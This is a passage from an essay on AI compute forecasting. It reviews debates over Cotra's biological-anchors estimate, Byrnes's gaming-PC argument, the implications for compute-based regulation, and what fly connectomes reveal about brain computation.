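Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that Moravec had tried something similar. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, bringing human-level AI. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

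Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and AI use computation in different ways. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI's arrival by asking when computers will have 20 watts of power, because we know how differently the two use energy. He argues that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how each uses it.

He also expects a well-designed AI to need less computation than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times per second, so anything a person does in under a second can involve only about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row in that time, and some problems take much less computation to solve that way. The hardware required therefore depends on how much people know about building AI, and he says we can't learn that from biology.

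Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's estimate was meant as a "soft upper bound", not as the exact amount of computation needed. He argues that if a crude method would work once computation was cheap enough, people would probably have AI by then, through that method or a better one. Karnofsky makes the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

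In response to the comparison with energy, he says he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI reliably got better as it used more power, and had begun to see and recognise speech as its power use approached the brain's. He thinks computation does follow this pattern.

Yudkowsky answered that an upper bound is useful only if the crude method works at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Other critics thought the obstacle might be a lack of suitable training data, which no amount of computing power would fix.

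### How the forecast has fared

By early 2026 many forecasters expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and a median in the 2050s looked too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Her estimate came mainly from a study of how quickly the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen. Progress on such an easy task turned out to be slower than progress at the frontier.

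She therefore expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to 600-fold and 140,000-fold increases. In 2025 John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and its forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The estimate of the brain's computation mattered much less. If the brain needed ten times as much computation, the forecast would move back by about 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or about one year at 10.7-fold growth. Carlsmith's whole range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s changes the date by only about four years at the measured 10.7-fold rate, or about eight if larger networks also need proportionally more training data. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only one guess, based on the human brain and tasks lasting hours to days, would barely change the result.

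Yudkowsky correctly expected AI sooner than Cotra did, but he thought it would take a new approach. So far, progress has come mostly from bigger and better versions of the existing one. Models have gone well past what he expected of GPT-4, though this isn't an exact test of his prediction because they now use training methods that GPT-3 didn't. Karnofsky's idea of an upper bound has held up better, since AI seems to be arriving earlier than the crude method alone would have allowed.

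Relying on the forecast may have done harm. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that Open Philanthropy's late dates influenced which work received funding. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and the pace of AI progress has surprised her since. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that by early March one of her January forecasts for the year, on the length of software tasks AI could complete, already looked too cautious.

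### Byrnes's case for a gaming PC

In January 2023 Steven Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single PC with an RTX 4090 gaming card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that researchers would already have spent about three years making such an AI efficient after learning how to build it. At the time, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for an AI with human abilities was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which would take thousands of these cards.

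Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* starts from Carlsmith's calculation and uses the lower figures for synapses and FLOP per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Byrnes guesses that a program written directly for a chip, without imitating neurons, could use about a hundredth of that, but he gives no calculation.

His best illustration is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly in real time on a 3,000-megahertz PC, which was about 1,000 times as fast as the original. Less exact programs had played the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, about eight times as fast as the console. The gap in computing power between emulating a brain and matching its abilities could be just as wide.

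The argument about memory is weaker. Byrnes guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has. He also guesses that GPT-3 could fit into 100 gigabytes and knows 100 times as many facts of this kind as a person. These guesses imply one gigabyte for that part of the cortex and ten for all of it. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A gaming card can read 10 gigabytes 100 times per second, but 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in its memory. Byrnes doesn't think this matters much, because people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

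Cannell objected that a compact store of knowledge is usually slow to use. The brain spreads its knowledge over many synapses and activates only a few at a time, which graphics cards handle poorly. Running its circuits as full matrices would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seems to do about as much thinking as the brain's language areas with a tenth of the computation. Cannell recalculated both figures and found them roughly equal, but even that result gives no sign that the brain's layout saves much computation.

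AI models in 2026 don't settle the question. One copy needs an estimated 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a range that includes the gaming card's speed of about 8 × 10^13. But on the Navier–Stokes problem, 10,000 such copies would have needed the arithmetic speed of at least 2,400 cards. Byrnes was also describing a kind of AI that he thinks will require important new ideas. His biggest source of doubt was that researchers might miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with more hardware.

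### What this means for limits on computing

If Byrnes is right, restricting large computing clusters could not stop people from running human-level AI. By his estimate of the brain's training cost, they could even train it on untraceable hardware. He adds that a high training cost might not stop them for long, because someone would eventually leak a trained model and others could adapt it cheaply.

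Recent training runs raise a similar problem. Anthropic's 10^26 FLOP run is a tenth of the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. Better algorithms make this more likely. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in four years, roughly as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime.

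A single number is also a crude way to set a limit. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests that a safety rule would have to consider a computer's design, speed, memory and running time. Measurements of working models can show what hardware is enough today. Brain estimates still help in guessing how much lower the requirement could go, since a person learns to do expert work with perhaps only a hundredth of the computation in a recent training run.

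### How much a fly's wiring adds

If tests on flies showed that every neuron needs a very detailed model, estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain would rise, perhaps beyond that of any existing computer. But the computation needed to prove a theorem would stay the same, because AI has already proved theorems on existing hardware. A fly connectome is therefore almost no help in estimating the computing power needed for abilities that machines already match.

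Brain size isn't a good guide to the abilities that machines still lack, either. Byrnes, following up a remark by Paul Christiano, estimates that the network in a chess program far better than any person has fewer than 50 million parameters, perhaps 23 to 46 million. The fly's brain is similar in size, with about 15 million connections, but it can find food, which the chess program can't do.

The fly could be more useful as a source of ideas. Today's AI models need far more examples than animals do, and a fly can learn to avoid a smell after very little experience. Working out how the fly does this would take experiments on living flies as well as the wiring diagram, but it might help engineers build AI that takes less computation to train.
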